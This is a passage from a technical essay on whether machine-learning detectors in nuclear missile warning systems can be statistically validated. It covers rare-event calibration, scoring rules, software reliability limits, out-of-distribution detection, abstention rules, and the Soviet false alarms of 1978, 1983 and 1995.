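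A likelihood ratio keeps the sensor evidence separate from that judgment. It doesn't rise just because a leader has become more worried, so that worry is less likely to be counted twice. Ratios from independent sensors can be multiplied. Engineers can also partly test the ratio on recorded launches and other events without agreeing on the chance of war. This separation also fits the old division of labor, in which sensor sites reported on their data and the NORAD commander assessed whether there was an attack.

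But a crew could easily mistake "99 times" for 99%, which is right only if the prior is 50%. Two commanders with different priors could also reach opposite conclusions from the same display, with no record of why. The ratio also depends on political conditions, since exercises and tests can lower it. For the final question of whether there is an attack, its numerator depends on simulated attacks.

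The best compromise is probably to show both the likelihood ratio and the posterior, along with the base rate that connects them, for example "likelihood ratio 99; base rate 1 in 1,000, set at 06:00; posterior 9%". The display could also show that the posterior would be 1% if the base rate were ten times lower and 50% if it were ten times higher, so that the crew can see how much depends on the judgment. Intelligence officials would set the base rate before an alarm and record their reasons, and the software would never revise it in response to its own alarms. Engineers would also have to reassess the likelihood ratio for crisis conditions. If nobody sets a base rate, the uncorrected score still reflects the one that the developer used in training.

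## Whether very small attack probabilities can be checked

Suppose a display gives an event a one-in-a-million probability of being an attack. An analyst would usually test that figure by collecting many events with the same score and counting the attacks among them. But the United States has never detected a nuclear missile attack, so the count is zero at every score. A long run of zeros still provides some information about the probability of an attack.

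### The rule of three

Suppose that every event has the same probability p of being an attack, and that the events are independent. The probability that n events include no attack is then (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long quiet run unlikely, so the run is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that gives the observed run a probability below 5%. The largest value they keep is the solution of

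(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on an event's probability after n independent trials in which it did not occur.

If a warning center had assessed 1,400 events and none was an attack, the 95% upper bound on the probability of an attack would be 3/1,400, or about 0.2%. That record would be compatible with a true probability of one in 1,000 or one in a billion. To support a figure of one in a million, the center would need about three million events without an attack.

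The public record is far smaller. Marsh lists the number of missile display conferences that evaluated possible threats each year from 1977 to 1983: 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255. The total of 999 gives a bound of 0.3%. At the 1983 rate, three million evaluations would take almost 12,000 years. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement*, also give a range of 43 to 255 a year, citing an earlier paper by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. Marsh's figures come from NORAD. If the earlier paper also used NORAD's figures, the agreement shows only that they were copied correctly.

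The bound also depends on which events the analyst counts. Adding Marsh's 17,796 routine conferences lowers it to about 0.016%. Counting only the six threat assessment conferences, which were serious enough to bring in senior officers, raises it to 39%. Each figure is correct for the kind of event counted. Marsh criticizes two earlier authors, Sennott and Crissey, for treating every evaluation of a possible threat as a false alarm, when NORAD's definition of a false alarm required a threat assessment conference.

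All three counts cover the same seven years, so they give the same information about how often attacks occur. Seven years without an attack rule out only rates above 3/7, or about 0.43 attacks a year. More sensitive sensors would record more harmless events and lower the bound per event, but they would provide no information about an enemy's plans. Even 70 years without an attack rule out only rates above about 4% a year, which is higher than the historical estimate of roughly 1%. The record also has a selection effect, because a large enough attack would probably have destroyed the organizations that keep it.

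The assumptions behind the rule are also doubtful. One Soviet exercise could produce several events, which are not independent trials. The probability of attack is not constant either, and most of the recorded events presumably took place in calm conditions. If none of the nine or so evaluations in a 13-day crisis was an attack, the upper bound for events in that crisis would be 28%. (With so few trials, the exact formula is better than 3/n.)

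### What a quiet record can rule out

The sum of a detector's probabilities is the expected number of attacks. Engineers can compare that sum with the number of attacks that occurred. The table shows this comparison for a detector that gives the same probability to each of Marsh's 999 events.

| Probability given to each event | Expected attacks | Chance of no attack if the detector is right |
|---|---|---|
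| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 3 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The absence of attacks in the record almost refutes the first detector's probabilities. If the probabilities p differ from event to event, the chance of no attack is the product of all the terms (1 − p). When the probabilities are small, this is about e^(−S), where S is their sum.

A few false alarms can cast doubt on a detector that gives high probabilities of attack. If a detector gives 90% to each of two independent events, and it is calibrated, the chance that both are false alarms is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If NORAD had put a 50% probability on attack at each of its six threat assessment conferences, the chance of six false alarms would have been 1 in 64 under the same assumptions.

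A record without attacks can never show that the reported probabilities were too low, because lower probabilities always make such a record more likely. Suppose the true risk is one in 1,000 per event and the detector reports one in a million. There is a 37% chance that 999 events will pass without an attack, and until one occurs, the record will give no sign of the error. The first attack would reveal it, since the detector had put the chance of any attack in the whole series at 0.1%, but by then the crew would already have relied on the wrong number.

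This asymmetry could lead engineers to set a detector's scores too low over time. They can lower the scores each time they find that the detector has overstated the danger, but if they rely only on peacetime outcomes, they will never find a reason to raise them.

### Scoring rules when nothing happens

The Brier score (the average squared error) and the log score normally reward accurate probabilities. The next table shows the penalties for two very small forecast probabilities.

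| | Forecast of 1 in 1,000 | Forecast of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty if there is no attack | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| Brier penalty if there is an attack | 0.998 | 0.999998 |
| Log penalty if there is no attack | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Log penalty if there is an attack | 6.9 | 13.8 |

After 1,400 events without an attack, the two forecasts' average Brier scores differ by 0.000001, because the Brier score squares errors that are already tiny. Rounded to four decimal places, both scores are 0.0000, even though one forecast is a thousand times the other.

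The log penalties add up to 1.4 for the higher forecast and 0.0014 for the lower one. The difference means that the quiet record is e^1.4, or about four, times as probable under the lower forecast, which is modest evidence for it. If the forecasts were instead one in a million and one in a billion, the same record would be only 1.001 times as probable under the lower one.

If there is no attack, the lower forecast does better on both scores, and a program that always reports zero gets a perfect result. Only the log score would clearly separate the three, and only if there were an attack.

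Earthquake forecasters have the same difficulty with rare events, although they have some earthquakes to test their forecasts against. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) studied forecasts around one in 1,000. They chose that figure because it is close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, in Italy, in the days before one struck there. They show that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast above 0.2%. In attack warning, the Brier score would therefore rank a detector that rules out attacks entirely above one that overstates their probability threefold. The log score depends on the relative difference, and Serafini and colleagues suggest it may suit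 alarm systems in which overconfidence could lead to deaths.

They also put confidence intervals around the difference between two forecasts' scores, so that an analyst can decline to choose between the forecasts when the difference is too uncertain. With 10,000 trials and forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033%, the Brier and log scores favor the higher forecast only if more than 12 events occur, and the lower one only if fewer than two occur. If the higher forecast were exactly right, the expected number of events would be ten, and the chance of more than 12 would be only about one in five. At the 1983 rate of evaluations, NORAD would need 39 years to collect 10,000 trials.

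A badly designed contest can also reward the wrong detector. Some earthquake forecasting experiments used a gambling score, in which each forecast's reward depends on the average of all the forecasts. Serafini and colleagues prove that with three or more entrants, this score can favor a false forecast over the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and three entrants report 0.1%, 0.3% and zero. Their average is 0.133%, which is above the true probability, so the largest expected reward goes to the entrant farthest below the average, the one that reported zero. A government that ranked detectors this way could buy the one least able to warn of an attack.

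### Why the high scores have no real attacks behind them

A president would act on a score of 90%, not one of 0.0001%, so the top of the scale most needs checking. But a calibrated detector would almost never give such high scores in peacetime. At least 90% of the events it scores at 90% or above must be attacks, so the frequency of these events can't exceed the base rate of attacks divided by 0.9. With a base rate of one in a million and 255 evaluations a year, the detector could give such a score at most about once in 3,500 years. A detector that raised 90% alarms every few years would therefore be badly calibrated for peacetime, but the absence of such alarms would not test whether its 90% scores are accurate.

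Testing a detector's confidence scores properly would take several real attacks. To show that alarms marked 90% are right more than half the time, an engineer would need at least five such alarms, all of them correct. If the alarms were right only half the time, the chance of five correct in a row would be 0.5^5, or about 3%.

Averages over all events hide errors in the highest scores. If a detector scores 100,000 events and gives 90% to only 20, of which half are real attacks, those 20 scores are 40 percentage points too high, but they add only 0.008 percentage points to the expected calibration error.

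A test of tail calibration avoids this dilution by using only extreme cases. For rainfall, an analyst might take just the days with more than 50 millimeters and check whether the forecasts gave the right probabilities for still larger amounts. The analyst can then raise the threshold and see whether any error grows as the cases become scarcer. This works because analysts can learn something about severe storms from ordinary ones, but a nuclear attack has no comparable series of smaller cases.

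Engineers can check even very small launch probabilities by grouping scores by powers of ten instead of in equal steps. If 100,000 hot spots have an average launch score of 0.03%, about 30 should turn out to be launches, and a count below 19 or above 41 would suggest that the scores are wrong. This doesn't work for attack probabilities, because the number of attacks in every group is zero, however finely the scale is divided.

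### Launches and simulations as substitutes

Real launches offer the best substitute for data from actual attacks. Marsh writes that NORAD uses foreign test launches to evaluate its system. Even when intelligence has warned of a test, the crews begin the conference procedure as if the missile were an unknown threat and stop when its projected impact point shows that it is not a threat. These launches test the sensors, the trajectory software and the crews together.

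Launches are common enough for the rule of three to be useful. The middle of the range that Hayes cites for quiet shifts in Colorado is 13 launches a shift. At that rate, the crews would see 3,000 launches in about 230 shifts. If the detector missed none of them, its miss rate for such launches would probably be below 0.1%.

Missed launches are hard to count because a foreign missile that nobody detected may leave no record. The measured miss rate would then be lower than the true one. Planned US and Canadian launches are better for measuring it because engineers know the schedule independently of the sensors. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction sorts these launches into types, including small research rockets that the sensors might detect but are not expected to. These rockets could help engineers find the faintest plume the system can detect.

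Space launches test whether a detector can tell a rocket bound for orbit from a missile, and theater missiles test it on weapons fired in war. Some theater missiles are real attacks, but they are a poor test of how a detector would judge a single missile heading for North America in peacetime. Once a regional war has begun, most missiles fired toward an enemy's forces are attacks, so hostile intent is easy to infer. In peacetime, every past missile heading for North America was a test or an exercise, so a detector trained on them would put the chance of attack at zero.

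Peacetime results may not apply in a crisis even for the simpler steps. Hayes describes a safeguard in the theater warning system that requires an operator to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. An error rate measured under the two-action rule would then probably be too low.

Engineers can simulate as many attacks as they want, but the simulations test the detector under the simulator's assumptions. If a detector catches all of 3,000 simulated attacks, its miss rate is probably below 0.1% for attacks like those. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a real attack would resemble the simulated ones, and don't know how the detector would perform if it didn't. They can then claim only that the miss probability is below 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10%. Another million simulations would reduce the first term but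 leave the 10% unchanged.

A second team could build its own simulator, and any disagreement between the two simulators would reveal weak assumptions. Agreement would be less informative if both teams relied on the same intelligence about an enemy's plans. A test scenario fooled people when it entered NORAD's live system, but this is weak evidence that simulated data are realistic. It shows only that the scenario matched what the crew expected an attack to look like.

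### The limits of testing

Testing aircraft software runs into a similar limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

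Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on one program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear and matter less individually. After 40 failures in one command and control system, total test time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after 130 it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also insist that test inputs must be statistically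 representative of real use, and that engineers cannot use reliability measured in one environment to predict it in another. For attack warning, representative inputs are even harder to get than enough test time, because nobody knows what a representative sample of nuclear attacks would contain.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take only 1.3 years. A detector that scores fewer than 300 possible threats a year seems to qualify. But they add that testers must determine whether each answer is correct. Fast testing would let a computer score three million recorded events in a few days, but it would not provide three million independent events with known outcomes, or even one real attack.

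Peacetime data are more useful for measuring the false alarm rate, since every harmless event is a valid trial. But to raise a base rate of one in a million to an even chance of attack, an alarm must have a likelihood ratio of about a million. Even if the detector never missed an attack, its false alarm rate would have to be at most one in a million. Testing that would take about three million harmless events without a false alarm.

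Combining two detectors replaces a long test with an assumption that their errors are independent. If each detector raises a false alarm in one harmless event in 1,000 and the assumption holds, both will be wrong together once in a million events. Checking that joint rate directly would again take about three million events. Butler and Finelli object to the same assumption in aircraft software, where engineers run separately written programs side by side. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. The errors of a satellite and a radar are more likely to be independent than those of two programs that read the same data, but past computer faults in the early warning system show that this assumption can still fail.

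Reliability testing works much better for the weapons than for the warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a STRATCOM instruction that requires the armed services to estimate weapon reliability from repeated operational tests, with a stated level of confidence. Over time, the tested weapons should form a random sample of the deployed force. The target reliabilities are far easier to test than a probability of one in a million. About 300 successes in a row would support a reliability of 99%. Each test also has a clear result, because observers can see whether the weapon worked.

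### A Bayesian reply

The rule of three uses only the run of quiet events, but engineers usually know more. Bayesian methods let them include that knowledge as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p.

Barrett and colleagues sometimes start with a uniform prior, in which every value of the attack probability p is equally likely. This gives the same estimates as Laplace's rule, so after n trials without an attack, the average estimate of p is 1/(n + 2), or about one in 1,000 for Marsh's 999 evaluations. The uniform prior starts from an average attack probability of 50% and makes any value below one in a million almost impossible, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Getting the average down to one in a million would take about a million trials without an attack.

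Conservative Bayesian inference, a method used in software safety, asks for less. An assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence can support and then assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that p is effectively zero and has no view on the other 10%. If that 10% rests on some value x, the average estimate after n quiet events is

[0.1 × x(1 − x)^n] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^n]

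A large x would conflict with the quiet record, and a tiny x would pose little danger, so the x that gives the highest estimate lies in between, close to 1/n, where n is the number of quiet events. After 999 quiet events, this worst case gives an estimated attack probability of about one in 25,000. Reaching one in a million would take about 39,000 quiet events. An assessor who began with 99% confidence would need only about 3,700.

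The method thus supports much stronger claims than testing alone, but most of that strength comes from the initial 90% or 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explain that such confidence in software could come from good engineering practice and mathematical proofs, which are evidence that a program has no faults at all. They call this evidence for its "probability of perfection". Engineers could gain high confidence this way in a short program that checks warning messages for impossible values, because they can state exactly what it should do. A learned detector is a much poorer candidate, since nobody can completely specify what an attack looks like.

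Such confidence is even harder to justify about the attack itself, because a program can be free of faults but no one can prove that a foreign government will never attack. The 90% would have to come from a political judgment, and the quiet events would support it only if they were also representative of the crisis in which the crew might need the detector.

In the same retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. They accept that faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but say that doubts then shift to the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. They want every reliability claim to come with a level of confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, also acknowledges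 how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

According to Hayes, STRATCOM's weapons instruction requires a service that cannot carry out enough tests to request a waiver, describe the risk, and estimate how large a loss of reliability its tests could still detect. This rule would also suit warning detectors. A supplier that claims an attack probability of one in a million could provide the same information. If its only evidence were 999 quiet events, the supplier would have to report that the true probability could be 3,000 times higher without the test revealing it.

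## Events the detector was never trained on

Tests on recorded events measure a detector's errors only on the kinds of event in the record. An out-of-distribution event is of a kind absent from the training data, such as the first flight of a new rocket, or sunlight reaching a satellite's sensor in a way nobody had recorded. The safest output for such an event may be abstention, which means reporting the event as uncertain or unfamiliar instead of classifying it. Engineers have to add this ability, because an ordinary classifier always assigns a class.

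### Why an unfamiliar event gets a familiar label

A detector with three classes (launch, wildfire and solar glare) divides 100% among them, whatever the satellite detects. Its launch score is therefore a conditional probability, the probability of a launch given that the event belongs to one of the three classes. To get the probability of a launch of a known kind, a user would have to multiply the score by the probability that the event belongs to one of those classes. If the score is 99% and the event has only a 20% chance of belonging to any of them, the result is about 20%. The softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores (logits) into percentages, does not include the probability that the event belongs to any of the classes.

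An even split of about 33% for each class would give the crew a reason for doubt, but the split can be very uneven. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane has a feature that happens to separate cats from dogs. An attack-warning detector could make a similar mistake with a satellite falling back into the atmosphere. Suppose the detector separates launches from fires mainly by speed, and the satellite moves faster than any missile in the archive. A typical launch has logits of 4, 1 and 0, which give a launch score of 93.6%. The satellite might get 8, 2 and 0, so its unusual speed would raise the score to 99.7% when it should count against a launch.

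Li and colleagues list adding a fourth class for everything else among the fixes that fail to solve the problem. A network learns a class from examples, and developers can supply examples only of unfamiliar things that someone has already thought of.

### Ambiguous events and Chow's rule

A detector may have reason to abstain on an event that lies between known classes. A faint plume might look exactly like a group of past events, half of them launches and half wildfires. The training data covers this kind of event well, and 50% is the right score. The falling satellite is a different reason to abstain, because it resembles no known class. More sensor data will probably settle the first case, so the crew should wait for the radar if it can. In the second case, radar data might only confirm that the object is strange, and the crew may need information from outside the sensors, such as a list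 of satellites due to fall.

Chow's rule deals with ambiguous events. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters, where a person could check the doubtful ones. The rule compares the expected cost of each answer with the cost of not answering. Suppose that missing a launch costs 100 units, a false report costs 20, and passing the event to an analyst, who then settles it, costs 2. If the probability of a launch is p, the expected costs are:

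- report a launch: 20 × (1 − p)
- dismiss the event: 100 × p
- abstain: 2

Abstaining has the lowest average loss when p is between 2% and 90%. At 50%, for example, the average loss is 10 units for reporting, 50 for dismissing and 2 for abstaining. If the analysts become busy and the loss from abstaining rises to 10 units, the range shrinks to between 10% and 50%. Above 16.7 units, abstaining never has the lowest average loss.

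By the same arithmetic, even a one-in-a-million chance of an attack justifies an evaluation if missing the attack would be more than a million times as bad as doing the evaluation.

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. It also would not stop the detector from reporting the falling satellite as a launch, because the score of 99.7% is far above the upper limit of 90%.

A risk-coverage curve shows how much a detector gains by abstaining. Coverage is the share of events that it classifies, and risk is its error rate on those events. As the developer raises the confidence required for an answer, coverage falls, and risk should fall with it. The table applies this to the 100 hot spots from the earlier calibration example, where the detector classifies every event scored above 50% as a launch. The last two columns add ten falling satellites, each with a launch score of 95%.

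| Confidence required for an answer | Coverage, 100 familiar events | Risk | Coverage with ten satellites added | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 18% | 100% | 25% |
| 70% | 90% | 14% | 91% | 23% |
| 90% | 70% | 13% | 73% | 24% |
| 95% | 0% | none | 9% | 100% |

On familiar events, the detector lowers its risk from 18% to 13% by abstaining on the 30% it is least certain about. When the satellites are included, the strictest setting has the highest risk, because the detector then answers only when it is wrong. A supplier who drew the curve from archived events would miss this.

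The curve is also uninformative for rare events, because a detector that always reports "no attack" has almost no risk at full coverage. A missed launch and a false report each count as one error in the risk, so a buyer should ask for a separate curve for misses.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

To catch events like the falling satellite, developers compute a second number that measures how unfamiliar the event is, and the detector abstains when that number exceeds a threshold. The simplest method treats an event as unfamiliar when its highest softmax percentage is low. Li and colleagues object that this measures doubt about which known label to assign, not whether the event is unfamiliar. The method therefore flags an ambiguous plume as unfamiliar and misses the falling satellite.

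The energy score is −ln(e^a + e^b + e^c), where a, b and c are the logits before the softmax. A higher energy suggests a less familiar event. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.07, and logits of 1, −2 and −3 give −1.07. The softmax percentages are the same in both cases because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score can therefore pick out an event with weak evidence for every class. But the falling satellite, with logits of 8, 2 and 0, has an energy of −8.00, so it appears more familiar than a typical launch.

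Other methods use the network's features, the numbers it computes before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an event's features lie from the average of the nearest class, relative to how much those features normally vary. For example, a burn 20 seconds longer than average is unremarkable if burn times normally vary by about 20 seconds, but very unusual if they vary by only two.

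Measuring distance from the training data works only if the network has kept the features that make the new event different. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could separate the three training classes without any feature that distinguishes a dog from a cat. They measured detection by the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 53.7%. In larger networks, selecting the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those features required the unfamiliar images, and the features that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

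In outlier exposure, the developer adds a varied collection of unrelated images to the training data and penalizes the network for being confident about any of them. The textures that Roschewitz and colleagues used to correct calibration are a related idea. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, compared their own method with 34 others and found that only outlier exposure had a better overall result. They warn that a network may learn to recognize only the outliers it was given, and that a sufficiently varied collection may not exist. For missile warning, the collection cannot include sensor records of rockets that have not yet flown.

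### Benchmark results

Researchers define a common measure, the false positive rate at 95%, in two opposite ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard set of tests, counts unfamiliar images as positives. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of them and reports the share of familiar images wrongly flagged. A detector that guesses at random would score about 95% (*OOD-RL-Bench*, 2026). Other researchers set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass.

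On the OpenOOD tests, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports rates of 60.9% for NINCO, a set of objects similar to the known classes, and 18.2% for close-up textures, which look very different. If the paper follows the benchmark's convention, its detector wrongly flags about three in five familiar images when set to catch 95% of the NINCO objects. The rate would probably be similar if the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images were swapped. The AUROC, which is the same either way, was 84.2% for NINCO. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would correspond to a rate of about 59% in both cases.

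*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test built from labelling errors in ImageNet. It uses 655 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled as an electric ray. The researchers tested eight conventional classifiers, each with 21 unfamiliarity scores, and eight models that compare images with text. When 95% of familiar pictures were accepted, even the best combination also accepted 51% of these unfamiliar ones. One strong classifier, using whichever score worked best on each test set, accepted 65% of them, compared with 16.9% of the pictures in another test set, NINCO, and 1.2% of those in a set of plants.

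Industrial images show the same pattern. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), the best method overall was applied to sorting almonds. When set to accept 95% of familiar items, it also accepted 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts.

Detectors can find events that look very different from anything in training, but they often miss those that resemble a known class, and an attacker would have reason to make a new weapon resemble something harmless. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every test set. All the methods also performed poorly when familiar objects appeared in unfamiliar conditions. A detector should not flag a dog as unknown because the photo is blurred. Likewise, a detector that reported a missile as "unknown" because it was seen through thin cloud would fail to give a warning.

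At the benchmark rates, a detector would wrongly flag many familiar events as unknown. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hot spots are of a new kind. At the false-positive rate for textures, a threshold that catches 95 of them also flags about 1,800 of the 9,900 familiar events, so only 5% of "unknown" outputs are correct. At the rate for NINCO, fewer than 2% are. In practice, the developer couldn't choose this threshold, because that requires a sample of the unfamiliar events.

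Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave the models that use text the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, to compare with the names of the known classes. The best model then accepted only 6% of the unfamiliar pictures, which suggests that it could already tell the objects apart but had lacked names for them. The best practical result, the 51% above, came from asking a language model to list about 20 close relatives of each known class. Warning analysts could draw up a similar list of research rockets, falling satellites and other things that resemble missiles, and this would help with everything on the list.

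### When unfamiliarity cannot be learned

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether a better algorithm could remove these errors. The algorithm they consider trains only on familiar events and is then tested on a mixture containing an unknown share of unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar events under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can achieve this if the combinations are unrestricted.

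The main obstacle is that some unfamiliar events produce the same sensor data as familiar ones. Suppose that 10% of familiar events and 40% of unfamiliar ones produce identical data, and that all other events are easy to tell apart. The detector must then flag either all of these indistinguishable events or none of them.

| Share of unfamiliar events (α) | Error if the detector passes the look-alikes | Error if it flags them |
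|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.4% | 0.99 × 0.1 = 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% |

Passing unfamiliar events is better in the first row, and flagging them is better in the second. But the training data contain only familiar events, so they are the same in both rows, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing even with more such data.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that learnable problems must meet:

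lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest error on familiar events + α × lowest error on unfamiliar events

In the example, a detector that passes everything makes no errors on familiar events, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar events. The right side of the condition is therefore zero and the left side is 0.4% or 5%, so the condition fails.

Removing the overlap is not always enough, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an unfamiliar kind of event could lie in any of them. The team proves a second impossibility result for this case, under certain limits on the rules the algorithm can choose from. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends both results to the AUROC, so even ranking events by unfamiliarity can be unlearnable.

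Fang and colleagues also show that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it is learnable when every unfamiliar event lies more than a known distance from every possible familiar one. The detector can then safely accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. With more examples, the accepted region grows to cover nearly all familiar events. Their results may help explain why detectors do well on benchmarks where such a gap exists.

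The most important step in attack warning is telling an attack from a test, but a missile fired as an attack can have the same plume as one fired as a test. If the detector was trained on an archive of tests, that plume would look familiar, and no unfamiliarity score computed from it could flag the attack.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) agrees that Petrov judged correctly but calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Other command centers would probably have recognized the error without him, and there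 is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. At most, it would have led to a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet leaders would normally then have waited for nuclear explosions on their territory before ordering a launch.

An algorithm had raised the alarm. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the sensors did not confirm a launch. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the system, in service for only nine months, was unproven. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

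Any account of what an "unknown event" output would have shown that night is conjecture. If the lighting was unlike anything in the system's short record, a distance score might have flagged it, and the display could have read "bright source, unfamiliar lighting, not classified". The equipment check could not have given the crew that warning, because hardware and software can work as designed even on data they were not designed for. But if the light closely resembled a rocket plume, the score would not have flagged it, and the system would have reported an ordinary launch and repeated the mistake with each further false launch.

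An "unknown" output would have mattered more to officers higher up the chain of command. Podvig writes that the alarm went automatically to the command center of the early-warning army and, it appears, on to the General Staff. Officers there could have received a message marked "unknown" instead of a missile attack warning. But a real launch in the same light would also have been marked "unknown".

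### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and reached an altitude of about 1,500 kilometers. A Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk detected it, and by all indications the system raised an alarm.

Popular accounts describe President Boris Yeltsin opening his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget terminal, to decide whether to retaliate. The story comes from Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used it to talk with military leaders. According to Podvig, no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the launch. No account claims that anyone issued even the preliminary command. Norway had announced its launch plans in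 advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

This time the radar had tracked a real rocket, so an "unknown" output could only have referred to the type of rocket. The Black Brant XII was much larger than anything previously launched from Andøya, and a detector trained on earlier launches from that site might have reported "rocket, unlike past launches from Andøya". This too is conjecture. A detector trained on missile tracks from around the world might have classified the rocket as a missile because its trajectory resembled those in the training data.

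An officer could have misread even the better output, since a new missile fired from an unexpected place would also be unlike past launches. The Norwegian notice would have resolved the question, but it was not in the radar data, so the most useful output would have prompted the officer to look for such a notice.

An unfamiliarity score would probably not flag a training exercise mistaken for a real attack, as happened in an earlier incident in the Soviet Union. On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar site ran its combat computer in training mode to show a visiting Communist Party official how the system worked. Podvig reports that the exercise data showed a missile attack from China, and that the alarm reached every higher command center before the early-warning army canceled it, about seven minutes before the projected impact. If a learned detector were trained on simulated attacks,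 an exercise like this could resemble its training examples more closely than any other attack would.

### Handing the event to the crew

When a detector abstains, people must decide, often quickly. By Marsh's figures, an abstention that takes the crew two minutes to resolve would use up most of the time a president has left after a second sensor detects a submarine-launched missile. The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule therefore depends on the kind of missile and how long it has been in flight.

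Hard cases also tend to arrive together. Suppose a crew assesses 20 events in a shift and the detector abstains on 5% of them, or one per shift on average. If the abstentions were independent, five or more would occur in about one shift in 400. But if they all come from solar glare that affects every event on one shift in 20, the average is the same, but the crew has 20 abstentions on that shift and none on the other 19. A salvo of a new missile would have a similar effect. A developer who reports only the average abstention rate hides this difference.

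Chow's rule implies that the detector should abstain less when the crew is overloaded, because each abstention does more harm then. The detector would classify more of the doubtful events itself, in the conditions where its scores are least reliable. A safer way to reduce the load is to group events with a common cause, so that the crew receives one message about glare over a region instead of 20 separate unknowns.

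The crew still has to interpret an "unknown" label. In a crisis, NORAD would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, and a crew trained that way could treat an unexplained event as one too. Soviet operators had the opposite tendency. Podvig writes that they widely considered their warning systems unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals with that in mind. There seems to be no published test of how warning crews interpret such a label.

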